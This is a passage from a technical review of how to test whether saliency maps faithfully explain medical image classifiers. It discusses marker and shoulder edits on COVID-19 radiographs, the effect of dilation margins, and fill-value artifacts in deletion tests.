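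Each p-value applies to one image. The 1,000 patches show how a network responds to edits of that radiograph but provide no information about other patients.

### What the marker swap established

Both radiographs still had a marker after the swap, so a missing marker cannot explain the changes in the outputs. The swap changed only the marker's style and the small area of background moved with it. The two outputs moved in opposite directions, as they should if the network associates one style with COVID-19 and the other with its absence. A general reaction to edited images would more likely have moved both outputs in the same direction.

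The effects look very different when expressed as probabilities. The positive image's probability fell from 0.99995 to 0.988, while the negative image's rose from about one in a million to just under 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, neither swap would have changed the classifier's answer. A practical threshold could be much lower, though, because positive images made up only 0.3% of Dataset I and 1.6% of Dataset II.

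The swap supports the saliency maps to the extent that they had highlighted these markers. But it doesn't by itself show that the maps distinguish influential markers from unimportant ones, because a map that highlighted every piece of text would also have passed this test.

The researchers therefore repeated the swap with two radiographs whose maps had not highlighted the markers. The outputs changed by only about 0.01 and 0.09, with p-values of 0.251 (r = 250) and 0.900 (r = 900), so these markers had no more influence than random patches. This comparison is the study's most direct evidence that the maps distinguished between markers the network used and markers it didn't. However, it includes only one pair of images with highlighted markers and one pair with markers that weren't highlighted, and the markers may have differed in other ways, such as size or style.

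The researchers cropped every radiograph to its central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the networks, but performance on external data did not improve. This is compatible with the swap result because a retrained network can learn other shortcuts, while the swap tested a network that had already been trained. The researchers suggest that these other shortcuts could include the size of the lungs relative to the image and the position of the shoulder blades.

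### What the shoulder move established

The shoulder experiment is the closest of these edits to a move test, but it differs from the procedure in the previous section because the map had not highlighted the shoulders in the original negative image. It highlighted them only after the researchers moved them. The experiment therefore tested a hypothesis about position that the researchers had formed by comparing many maps, not whether one map had correctly marked a region of that radiograph.

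Expected Gradients scales each pixel's score by how far the pixel differs from the COVID-negative baselines, which helps explain why the shoulders were not bright at first. In those baselines, the shoulders usually lie slightly below the top border. A negative image with its shoulders at the usual height resembles the baselines there, so the scores tend to be small even if the network is very sensitive to shoulder position. The low scores meant only that the shoulders did little to set this image apart from other negatives, and moving them could still change the output.

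It's also doubtful that the edit removed anything. The method includes no step for filling in the original region, and the caption for the second radiograph describes the patch as copied to the top corners. If the original shoulders stayed in place, the change combines the effects of covering the corners and adding a second copy of the shoulders. It would not include the removal effect from the three-part split described earlier.

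The random patches address part of this problem. They covered the same corners with the same amount of unrelated content, so neither patch size nor the loss of the original corners can explain why the shoulders had a larger effect. But they did not control for whether the altered image was anatomically plausible. A piece of lung or abdomen in the top corner produces an image no patient could have, whereas a shoulder there looks roughly like a radiograph with high shoulders. The network may have responded to the shoulders' position, as the researchers concluded, or its response may partly reflect that only the shoulder patches looked like normal anatomy.

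Shoulders from another COVID-negative patient would make a better control. The tester could paste them once at their usual height and once in the top corners. Both images would contain recognizable shoulders from the same source, so a higher output for the second would be stronger evidence that the classifier was responding to the shoulders' position.

This shortcut may work in more than one hospital, because positive images in both datasets tended to show the shoulders higher than negative images did. The direction of the X-ray beam doesn't fully explain this difference. In the Spanish data, 58% of positive images and 5% of negative images used a front-to-back beam, but in Dataset I, 26% of positive images and 40% of negative images did. According to DeGrave, some other aspect of patient positioning probably remained consistent between the datasets. A classifier that relied on shoulder position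 could do well on external data without detecting disease, so an external test alone might miss the fault.

### Repeating the edits on more radiographs

To test whether these results held more widely, the researchers repeated both experiments on random samples. They swapped markers in 10 positive and 10 negative images, and moved the shoulders in 20 negative images. DeGrave reports p = 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ for each experiment.

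These p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of measurements. Each pair was the change caused by the real edit and a control value from 1,000 random patches in the same image. The test ranks the 20 differences by size, adds the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately, and takes the smaller sum. That sum was zero in both experiments because the real edit caused a larger change than the control value in all 20 images.

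The reported p-value matches the usual normal approximation for this test. An exact calculation gives a smaller value of 2/2²⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is the probability that all 20 differences would have the same sign if each were equally likely to be positive or negative.

However, this control was easier to beat than the one for single images, because it was the average change over the random patches, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, if half of the random swaps raise the log odds by 2 and the other half lower them by 2, the average change is zero. A marker swap that changes the log odds by 0.5 then beats the control, even though every random swap had a larger effect. The results show a consistent effect across images, but not how often the real edit had a larger effect than individual random swaps.

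The samples also consisted of radiographs with text markers, whether or not the maps highlighted those markers. This makes the experiment better evidence that the networks generally used markers, but it does not test the maps.

Another check did select pixels by their saliency. In 100 radiographs that the network considered negative, the researchers took the 10% of pixels with the highest scores and replaced them with the corresponding pixels from an average image. They compared the result with replacing random pixels. The plotted differences indicate that the highlighted pixels raised the output more, as a faithful map would predict. (The accompanying text describes the shift as more negative, which appears to be a slip.)

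The rise in output combines two effects. The average image came from COVID-positive radiographs, so the edit both removed evidence for a negative result and added content typical of a positive one.

### Pasting objects into photographs

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) had already studied what happens when an object appears in an unexpected place in an ordinary photograph. In *The Elephant in the Room*, they tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and give it a label and a confidence score. The researchers cut an object out of one photograph along its annotated outline, pasted it into another and moved it across the image in small steps. A typical pair of photographs produced about a thousand test images.

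In their main example, they pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at another it labeled the elephant a chair. The detector also missed a cup and a book at some positions and relabeled a chair as a couch, sometimes even when the elephant did not overlap the affected object.

To measure how common such effects were, the researchers took 29 images and moved a pasted object across each one in steps of 5 pixels. They matched the new boxes to the originals and calculated the average overlap, with missing or extra boxes lowering the score. The table gives the percentage of positions where the score fell below a lenient threshold of 0.5 and a very strict one of 0.99.

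| Positions included | Score below 0.5 | Score below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% | 75.6% |
| No original object more than 20% covered | 6.7% | 51.3% |
| No original object covered at all | 4.5% | 22.4% |

Most of the serious disruption occurred where the pasted object covered something, which is a practical reason to separately measure the effect of covering the destination in a move test. But 4.5% of the positions without overlap also fell below the lenient threshold, so moving a region to an apparently empty destination can still change how the rest of the image affects the output.

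Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new places within the same photograph, which removes the possible objection that the detector had never seen an elephant and a living room together. The errors still occurred. For example, the detector labeled a cow's foot a remote control when the copy was near a television. The original objects stayed in place, as the shoulders probably did in the radiograph. The researchers illustrated the effect with four randomly picked images but did not give percentages.

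The pixels around an object can change how a detector labels it. In one example, researchers altered the surroundings of a partly visible cat without changing the cat's own pixels. The detector labeled the cat a zebra in the original image, and still did when everything outside the cat's bounding box was blacked out. When the researchers also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

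The percentages do not transfer directly to diagnostic classifiers. Detectors usually discard boxes that overlap a more confident one, so hiding an object can bring back a discarded box, which can cause further changes elsewhere in the image. A classifier that gives one probability for a whole radiograph has no such step, but it does combine features from wide areas of the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues think this kind of mixing probably caused most of the errors they saw. They also point out that pasting creates abrupt edges unlike those in natural images.

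### Pasting a salient region into other photographs

Rosenfeld and colleagues chose their objects without using saliency maps, whereas Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, pasted a region that a map had highlighted. Their map was unusual because it was designed to explain mistakes. A convolutional network detects patterns such as edges and textures with small sets of weights called filters. For a misclassified image, the method uses gradients to find the filters to which the error is unusually sensitive, then highlights the pixels that most affect this sensitivity.

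The main example was a photograph of a great white shark that the network had labeled a killer whale. The map highlighted a seal and a boat. Covering all of the most salient areas corrected the label, but covering the seal alone did not. This is evidence that the network had not simply mistaken the seal for a killer whale. The researchers suggest that it associated killer whales with a combination of sea animals and human-made structures, which often appear together in its training images.

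They then pasted the seal and the boat onto 40 other shark photographs that the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. This adds to the covering experiment by showing that the region could push the network toward the same wrong answer in other images.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the seal and boat from the general effect of pasting, because it did not include random regions of the same size pasted onto the same photographs. Covering part of a shark with almost anything might make the network less confident that it is a shark and raise the probability of other sea animals. An equal chance of a rise or a fall is therefore the wrong baseline, even though 39 or more rises out of 40 would be extremely unlikely under it.

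The average of 3.75% is also hard to interpret without the starting probabilities, because equal changes in probability can correspond to very different changes in log odds. All 40 tests used the same region from the same photograph, so they provide good evidence that the region's effect was repeatable, but little evidence of how often the saliency method finds regions like it.

Levin and colleagues used random controls in a larger covering experiment. In misclassified photographs, they covered the most salient pixels outside the box around the main object. On average, the network's confidence in the correct class rose and its confidence in the wrong class fell (p < 0.05 for both). Covering the same number of random pixels outside the box had no statistically significant effect. This supports the method on many images, although the experiment tested covering pixels, not moving them.

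### Related experiments on medical images

Radiograph markers have also misled networks outside chest imaging. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021) describes a study in which Paul Yi and co-authors tested a network that separated normal from abnormal radiographs of the upper limb. On the original images, the network had an AUC of 0.844 and often emphasized laterality markers or the technologist's initials. Covering these labels raised the AUC to 0.857 and shifted the network's emphasis to the bones. The labels alone gave an AUC of 0.638, which confirmed that they carried information about the diagnosis.

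Yi and co-authors could not determine which aspect of the labels was responsible, because covering a label removes its style, position and text together. Swapping labels at the same position between two images could have helped, since this changes the style or text but not the position. Moving a label within an image would change only its position.

In dermatology, researchers have altered the skin itself. DeGrave describes a study of a commercial skin cancer detector, approved for use in Europe, that compared the detector's outputs before and after someone drew on patients' skin with gentian violet, a dye surgeons use to mark lesions. The study found that the detector relied partly on the ink. Because the ink was really on the skin, no pasted border or artificial fill could affect the result. This method works for ink and other objects that can be added safely, but it can't be used to move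 a patient's tumor.

None of these experiments took a large set of diagnostic images, used a fixed threshold to cut out the regions that saliency maps highlighted, and moved those regions systematically. Recent work on faithfulness in medical imaging has used other methods. Jaheen, for example, filled in breast lesions in place, and Poolpol and colleagues deleted patches from breast MRI scans. A systematic study of moving regions may exist in radiology, pathology, dermatology or retinal imaging. If not, no one has measured how often moving a highlighted region changes a diagnostic classifier's output more than moving a comparable region that the map did not highlight.

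## How far the cut extends beyond the highlighted region

Researchers have to decide how much of the surrounding area to cut out with each highlighted region. A tight cut may leave part of a lesion behind, and a wide one also removes healthy tissue, so the same map can pass a test at one width and fail at another.

### How dilation enlarges a cut

Dilating a mask M by a distance d produces a larger mask, M_d, which contains every pixel within d of the original:

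M_d = {p : |p − q| ≤ d for some pixel q in M}

To dilate a mask, software usually centers a small shape, the kernel, on each pixel of the mask and adds all the pixels the kernel covers. A round kernel 7 pixels wide extends the mask by 3 pixels in each direction, because one of the 7 is the center pixel. "A dilation of 7" could therefore mean a margin of either 7 pixels or 3.

Even a narrow margin can add a lot of area. Adding a margin of width d to a disc of radius r multiplies its area by ((r + d)/r)², so a 5-pixel margin around a disc with a 10-pixel radius multiplies the area by 2.25. In a three-dimensional scan, the exponent is 3. A 7 mm margin around a spherical lesion with a 3 mm radius multiplies the volume by (10/3)³, or about 37, so the lesion makes up less than 3% of the cut.

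How much a margin enlarges the cut also depends on the shape of the highlighted region. Four separate discs with a radius of 5 pixels have the same total area as one disc with a radius of 10. Adding a 5-pixel margin quadruples the area of the four discs, provided they don't merge, but multiplies the area of the single disc by only 2.25. With the same margin, a map that highlights scattered patches therefore leads to a much larger cut than one that highlights a compact region of equal area.

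A larger cut can have a larger effect simply because it hides more of the image and makes it look stranger to the classifier. The random control regions need the same starting shape and the same dilation as the highlighted region. Here are invented figures for a round nodule with a radius of 10 pixels, where each fall is the drop in log odds after covering the region:

| Margin (pixels) | Area relative to the original cut | Fall, highlighted region | Average fall, random regions | Difference |
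|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 9.00 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

As the cut widens, the fall for the highlighted region keeps growing, but the difference between it and the fall for random regions stops growing at 10 pixels. Beyond that point, widening the cut adds no more to the fall than it would anywhere else in the image. Comparing the fall of 3.2 with the fall for undilated random regions would overstate the effect specific to the nodule by more than half.

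In a move test, dilation changes all three parts of the result because the tester removes more at the source, covers more at the destination and pastes more of the region's old surroundings. It also limits where the region can go, since a disc of radius r with margin d must move at least 2(r + d) to avoid overlapping its original position. For the nodule above, a shift of 60 pixels allows a margin of at most 20 pixels.

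The tester can keep the covered area identical in every image by covering the source and the destination with the same wide margin, then pasting the nodule with 0, 5, 10 or 20 pixels of its own surroundings. Any difference in the results then comes from the tissue that moved with the nodule or from the position of the seam.

### Why a margin can change the result

At least four explanations are possible when the result depends on the margin, and they have different implications for the saliency map.

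| Explanation | What the margin adds | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The map is coarse | Parts of the lesion that the thresholded map did not cover | The margin matters for a mask taken from the map, but not for an expert's outline of the same lesion |
| The outline misses the lesion's edge | A thin rim of diseased tissue | The effect stops growing at the limit of a second, more generous expert outline |
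| The classifier compares the lesion with adjacent tissue | The tissue it uses for comparison | Changing only the adjacent tissue alters the output, and similar healthy tissue from elsewhere works as well as the original |
| A shortcut lies nearby | A tube, marker or implanted device | The output jumps when that object enters the cut, and removing the object alone also changes the output in images without the lesion |

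With the 32-pixel Grad-CAM cells described earlier, a small lesion can lie up to 16 pixels from the center of its cell, horizontally and vertically. If the effect levels off once the margin reaches about that distance, the margin may only be correcting for the map's low resolution. If the effect keeps growing as the margin widens over several cells, it needs another explanation.

Covering only the ring between the original mask and the dilated one, while leaving the area inside the original mask visible, helps show why dilating the mask changes the output. The output should change if the classifier compares the lesion with its surroundings or uses a shortcut in the ring. It may barely change if the ring contains only a rim of the lesion, since the rest of the lesion is still visible.

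Suppose a classifier takes the average brightness of each spot in the lungs, subtracts that of the ring around it, multiplies the difference by 10 and outputs the highest result as log odds. A nodule with a brightness of 0.7 in tissue with a brightness of 0.4 scores 3.0. If the tester cuts tightly around the nodule and moves it into tissue with a brightness of 0.6, the output falls to 1.0. If the cut includes the ring, the output stays at 3.0. Both results are correct for this classifier, but the tester could not tell from either width alone that it measures contrast.

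### Tissue around multiple sclerosis lesions

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from a segmentation model, which scores every voxel (three-dimensional pixel) of a scan instead of giving one output for the whole image. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) trained a 3D U-Net, a convolutional segmentation network, to find multiple sclerosis lesions in the brain's white matter. The scans came from 687 patients, and each combined two MRI sequences: FLAIR, on which the lesions look bright, and MPRAGE, on which they look dark.

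The researchers selected 178 lesions with volumes between 90 and 120 mm³, close to the average and roughly the volume of a sphere 3 mm in radius. For each lesion, they set every voxel outside it to zero and ran the network. They then restored the surroundings by dilating the visible region 25 times, until it extended up to 25 mm from the lesion's border. At each step, they recorded the average score inside the lesion and counted the lesion as detected if at least one of its voxels scored above 0.3.

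The network did not detect the lesions when no surrounding tissue was visible. Its scores rose as the margin of visible tissue widened and leveled off at 12 to 15 mm. A 7 mm margin was enough for it to detect all 178 lesions. The scores varied most at 3 mm, where some lesions already scored high and others were still undetected.

Seven millimeters is the margin at which the last of the 178 lesions passed a lenient detection test, so many lesions needed less. The average score stopped rising at a margin of 12 to 15 mm. For a sphere with a radius of 3 mm, a 7 mm margin makes the visible volume about 37 times as large, a 12 mm margin 125 times, and a 15 mm margin 216 times.

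Spagnolo and colleagues also moved lesions in a qualitative experiment on 10 patients. The network detected a clearly visible lesion when they placed it in a healthy part of the white matter, but not when they placed it outside the skull, even with 3 mm of its original surroundings attached.

The successful move to other white matter suggests that the network did not need the lesion's original neighbors, which counts against a shortcut near the original site. This result is also what the comparison explanation predicts. The failure outside the skull does not show that the new position was the problem, because in the dilation experiment 3 mm of tissue was not enough for some lesions even at their original location. Repeating the move with 7 mm and 15 mm of tissue would be more informative.

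The saliency maps are also consistent with the model comparing the lesion with its surroundings. They showed gradients averaged over several noisy copies of each scan. On FLAIR, the gradients were mostly positive inside a lesion and negative around it, so slightly brightening the surroundings would lower the lesion's score. On MPRAGE, where lesions are dark, the signs were reversed.

Completely blacking out the surroundings on FLAIR prevented detection, although by that logic darkening them should raise the score. Gradients describe the effect of much smaller changes. A black background is also unlike anything inside a brain, so the experiment doesn't show whether detection failed because useful tissue was missing or because the fill looked strange. Filling the margin with healthy tissue from another part of the brain would have helped.

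The gradient maps also extended much farther than the tissue that affected the scores. Their values fell to zero about 44 mm from a lesion's border, but restoring tissue beyond 15 mm made no further difference to the average score. A tester who set the margin by the full extent of the maps would have cut out far more tissue than necessary.

These distances apply to average-sized lesions and to one network, which processed the scan in blocks of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels. Spagnolo and colleagues expect that a network trained on larger blocks might need more surrounding tissue. A classifier that pools information from the whole image could also behave differently.

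The required margin may also depend on the size of the object. In *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024), the researchers started with only the segmented object visible and dilated the visible region until the network's segmentation matched its original one with a Dice score above 0.9, where 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match. Smaller objects generally needed more dilation steps on abdominal CT scans and ordinary photographs, but this trend did not appear in artificial images made from pictures of clothing.

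Hasany and colleagues then removed unnecessary pixels from the enlarged region. The remaining region averaged about 11 times the object's area for a U-Net on the CT scans, but only about a fifth of the object's area for a different network on the photographs. The researchers suggest that organs need more context because they often resemble adjacent tissue, but had not tested this.

### Chest radiographs with and without the lungs

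In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers directly and worked with larger regions. They used 93,203 frontal chest radiographs from PadChest, a public dataset, and took automatically generated lung outlines from another dataset. The classifiers had to recognize five conditions: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion).

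The researchers prepared the images in five ways:

1. The full image.
2. The image without the lungs, using their precise outline.
3. The image without a rectangular box around the lungs.
4. Only the lungs, using their precise outline.
5. Only the contents of the box.

For each version, they trained five DenseNet-121 networks by five-fold cross-validation, leaving out a different fifth of the training images each time. They then tested every network on all five versions of the test images. The region in this study came from anatomy, not from a saliency map, so a coarse map can't explain the results.

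For all five conditions, the networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. For effusion, the average AUC was 0.86 without the lungs and 0.47, slightly below chance, with only the lungs (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024, preprint version). When the visible region was the whole box, which also includes the heart and the area between the lungs, the AUC rose to 0.91.

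The 0.47 doesn't mean that the images of the lungs contained no usable information. Networks trained and tested on the same version reached AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for effusion, including those that saw only the lungs. The networks trained on full images could not use that information once black had replaced everything else. (The outline itself may also have given the retrained networks a clue.)

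Some of the good results without lungs aren't evidence of shortcuts, because removing only the lungs leaves the heart visible, which is where a radiologist would look for cardiomegaly. Effusion lies in the space around the lungs, so it can also fall outside the removed area. Removing the box is a more severe test, but networks trained on images without it still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Simple models given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored between 0.60 and 0.77. The networks did better than these models, so the image outside the box contained information beyond those three facts.

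Sourget and colleagues dilated the lung masks and retested the networks trained on full images to find out how far the useful information extended. When they kept only the lungs, the results came close to those for full images at a dilation factor of about 50. When they removed the lungs instead, most conditions showed their largest drop at a factor of 100 or more, when the mask covered most of the image. The AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until none of the image was left.

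The paper does not state the unit of the dilation factor. If the factor is the kernel's width in pixels, a factor of 50 adds a margin of about 25 pixels, or 5% of the width of the study's 512 × 512 pixel images. If it is the distance added on each side, the margin is 50 pixels, or 10%. On a radiograph 40 cm wide, these margins would be about 2 cm and 4 cm. In the study's example, the mask covers the whole image at a factor of 300 or more. This hints that the factor is the kernel's width, because few points in a chest radiograph are hundreds of pixels from the lungs.

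Either margin is wide enough to include the edge of the heart, the diaphragm, fluid around the lungs, and nearby tubes or devices. The sweep therefore shows that the networks used content outside the lung outline, but not whether that content was a missed edge, adjacent tissue used for comparison, or a shortcut. The researchers favor the shortcut explanation, partly because of two further analyses.

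Sourget and colleagues used SHAP maps. For cardiomegaly, the maps highlighted the heart and, in one patient, a pacemaker, which is often associated with heart disease but doesn't enlarge the heart. On images without the lungs, the maps also highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no apparent medical reason. These are individual examples. They also note that SHAP could miss a shortcut spread across the whole image, such as noise from a particular scanner.

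In the other analysis, a radiology resident with five years of experience read 75 radiographs, three for each combination of condition and image version. Images without the lungs or the box contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found 2, both in images without the lungs. One of these was a case of cardiomegaly in which the heart was still visible. The networks were apparently using features that this reader could not use or did not recognize as evidence. But the resident also found the full images difficult, partly because he did not know the direction of the X-ray beam, and one reader can't represent radiologists in general.

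Testing on radiographs from another dataset was inconclusive. For effusion, the average AUC was 0.72 for networks trained on full images and 0.63 for those trained on images with the lungs removed, but only 0.53 for those trained on the lungs alone. All the networks were tested on full images, so for those trained on masked images, both the hospital and the type of image were new.

### Fundus photographs and the optic disc

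Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with Chákṣu, a dataset of 1,345 color photographs of the back of the eye (the fundus). The task was to detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Here the average AUCs looked much more like those of a classifier that relied on the right region:

| Images used for both training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
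|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Only the optic disc, precise outline | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Without the disc, precise outline | 0.58 |
| Without a box around the disc | 0.44 |

The dilation experiment revealed a problem that these figures did not show. The researchers enlarged the masks for only one class at a time, either the healthy eyes or those with glaucoma. For networks trained on images of the disc alone, the extra retina made the two classes perfectly separable, and the AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest dilation factor, 5, and stayed there up to 500.

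The researchers interpret this as a sign that the networks relied on the size of the disc. Disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma. The relevant measure is how much of the disc is taken up by the cup, the hollow at its center. But dilation enlarges the visible patch and leaves the disc inside it the same size, so the result shows that networks trained on cut-out discs responded to the size of the cut-out. This may not be true of networks trained on full images. The result also shows why a tester must use the same margin for every class.

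SHAP maps for the full fundus images highlighted the disc. They also highlighted the boundary of the eye, where the three cameras left different traces, such as printed text. A highlighted disc would look reassuring even if the network measured only the disc's size.

Comparing the network's internal representations did not resolve this. For networks trained on full images, the last set of features before the output was far more similar to the original when the disc was missing (a cosine similarity of 0.97) than when only the disc remained (0.69). The AUCs showed the opposite pattern. Sourget and colleagues think the similarity may be high because removing a small disc changes few pixels.

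Removing the disc reduced performance much less in an earlier glaucoma study than it did on Chákṣu. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) trained and tested networks on fundus photographs with different parts masked. According to Sourget and colleagues, these networks still performed well without the disc. A margin that removes nearly all the useful information in one dataset may therefore not do so in another.

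Information outside the disc is not necessarily a shortcut, because glaucoma also damages nerve fibers in the surrounding retina. Hemelings and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same kind of masked images, so their results show that the rest of the photograph contained useful information, but not that a network trained on full photographs would have used it.

### Reporting a range of widths

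A dilation sweep repeats the test at several margin widths, from zero to well beyond the point where the result stops changing, so that the tester doesn't have to rely on a single width. The report should give each margin in millimeters as well as pixels, because resizing an image changes the physical size each pixel represents. It should also give the kernel's shape and the actual area of the cut, which may be smaller than the formula predicts when the mask reaches the edge of the image.

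At every width, the results for the highlighted region are best reported alongside those for random regions with the same original shape and margin. It also helps to run the sweep in both directions, once covering the growing region and once leaving only that region visible. In the PadChest experiment, one direction gave a distance of about 50 and the other gave 100 or more.

A tester who tries several margin widths and then picks the one with the strongest result is more likely to report a chance finding. To avoid this, the tester can choose the width on one set of images and test it on another. Alternatively, the tester can average the fall in log odds over all the widths for each region, then rank the highlighted region's average among those of the random regions. This gives one comparison per image, however many widths the tester tried.

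Studies should plot curves for individual images as well as the average, because a smoothly rising average can hide sudden jumps at different distances. A jump when a pacemaker enters the cut means something different from a gradual rise as more lung becomes visible. Spagnolo and colleagues also plotted the number of lesions detected at each step alongside the average score. These counts are more informative than the single figure of 7 mm, which depends entirely on the lesion that needed the widest margin.

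## Edges, mask shapes and fill values

Removing a region from an image adds artifacts that a classifier can react to. The fill creates a new edge where it meets the surrounding tissue, the outline of the hole can reveal what used to be there, and the fill itself may look like disease or healthy tissue. The classifier's output may therefore change even if it never used the removed region.

### How the artifacts arise

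The early layers of a convolutional network respond to abrupt changes in brightness. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor gives 0.1 where lung of brightness 0.3 meets a faint nodule of brightness 0.4, but −0.3 where the lung meets a black fill. The response to the fill's edge is three times as strong as the response to the nodule's. Scattered masks create more edge than compact ones. The four small discs in the earlier dilation example have twice the total perimeter of the single large one.

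A tester can estimate the effect of the edge alone by drawing a thin black line just outside the mask and leaving everything inside it visible. If the line changes the output almost as much as filling the whole region does, the test provides little evidence about the region's content.

The mask's outline matters most when it follows the lesion closely. Many breast cancers have spiky borders, and a black patch with the same border keeps the cancer's shape, size and position. A box hides the shape, but its dimensions may still reflect the lesion's size.

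The fill can also resemble one of the classes. On a radiograph, a pneumothorax appears as a dark area without the fine vessels of normal lung, so a black patch near the edge of the lung may raise the score for pneumothorax. A white patch can resemble fluid. Filling a region with zeros makes it gray, not black, if the software has rescaled the image so that its average brightness is 0.

Random control regions correct for the effect of the mask itself only if they lie in the same kind of tissue as the highlighted region. A black square can look like a pneumothorax at the edge of the lung but not over the spine, so subtracting the effect of a square over the spine would not remove the effect of that resemblance.

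### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) coined the term missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* for the errors that arise when a model reacts to the substitute for missing pixels. They used ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, to compare ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a small vision transformer. They divided each photograph into 16 × 16 pixel patches and removed more and more of them. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50, but for the transformer they deleted the patches' tokens, the vectors that represent patches inside the network, so no replacement pixels were needed.

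When the researchers blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph covered with black squares slightly resembles. Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the old ones. The transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of this contrast.

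Jain and colleagues then examined how this affects saliency maps from LIME, a method that hides different combinations of patches and scores each patch by its effect on the output. They ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colors, and the top-ranked patches agreed between colors hardly more than random rankings would.

They also ran a deletion test with four patch rankings: one from the tested network, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and one random. On ResNet-50, deleting the top patches changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four rankings, so the test could not distinguish the network's own map from a random order. On the transformer, the network's own map did best, and the random order changed few predictions. ResNet-50's own map also did best after the network was trained on partly blacked-out images, which is one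 argument for the retraining tests covered later.

A diagnostic network may have only two or three classes, with no unrelated class, such as ImageNet's "crossword puzzle", to which it can assign strange images. Any disturbance that changes the output therefore shifts it toward one of those few classes, and the shift can be mistaken for a medically meaningful change.

### Four ways of deleting patches from breast MRI

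In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the fill matters for a diagnostic model. They used 1,022 single-breast MRI samples labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", split by patient into 792 training, 114 validation and 116 test samples. Their classifier applied a vision transformer to each slice and combined the slices with a second transformer.

The researchers tested seven saliency methods by deleting patches in steps of 5%, most salient first. They used four deletion strategies. The first two filled the patches with black or white. Intensities were measured in standard deviations from the mean, so the researchers used −10 for black and +10 for white, both outside the range of the test images. The third strategy used the lowest intensity in each image as the fill, and the fourth, attention masking, used no fill.

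The table gives the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes. Lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Image minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
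| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout all combine attention weights with the gradient of a class score. The remaining two methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, scored 0.407 and 0.413 with attention masking. For GMAR with attention masking, the study also prints values of about 0.445 in another table, so its figure is uncertain.)

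With black fill, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the difference was 0.176 and the intervals were far apart. The two best methods scored about the same under both strategies, but the random order's score changed from 0.355 to 0.512. Black patches apparently lowered the model's confidence wherever they were, so a good map could do little better than chance.

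Filling with the image's own minimum gave a difference of 0.153, most of the difference that attention masking achieved. This fill is useful for convolutional networks, which have no attention to mask. It may not work as well elsewhere, because a value within the normal range can still be wrong for its location. The darkest value in a radiograph, for example, would look like air inside the lung.

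### How attention masking works

In a transformer, patch i draws on patch j with an attention weight a_ij, which the network computes from a score s_ij:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

To remove patch j, the tester sets s_ij to minus infinity for every i. Its exponential is then zero, so no other patch receives anything from patch j, and the remaining weights grow to add up to 1 again. For example, if a patch gives three others weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the one with weight 0.5 changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. If the tester does this in every layer, the result for the remaining patches is the same as if patch j's token had been absent from the start.

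Dropping patches from a transformer's input requires no fill value because the removed pixels never enter the calculation. It also avoids an artificial edge if the network processes each patch separately before the first attention layer. But the tester can only remove whole patches, which may be larger than a small lesion. The remaining tokens also encode their positions, so the network could in principle use the outline of the gaps. And a network trained only on complete images may respond differently to an incomplete set of patches simply because some are missing.

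In a move test, attention masking can replace the fill at the source and the cover at the destination, but not the paste, which still needs pixels. If the tester moves whole patches to positions on the same grid, the seams fall on patch boundaries.

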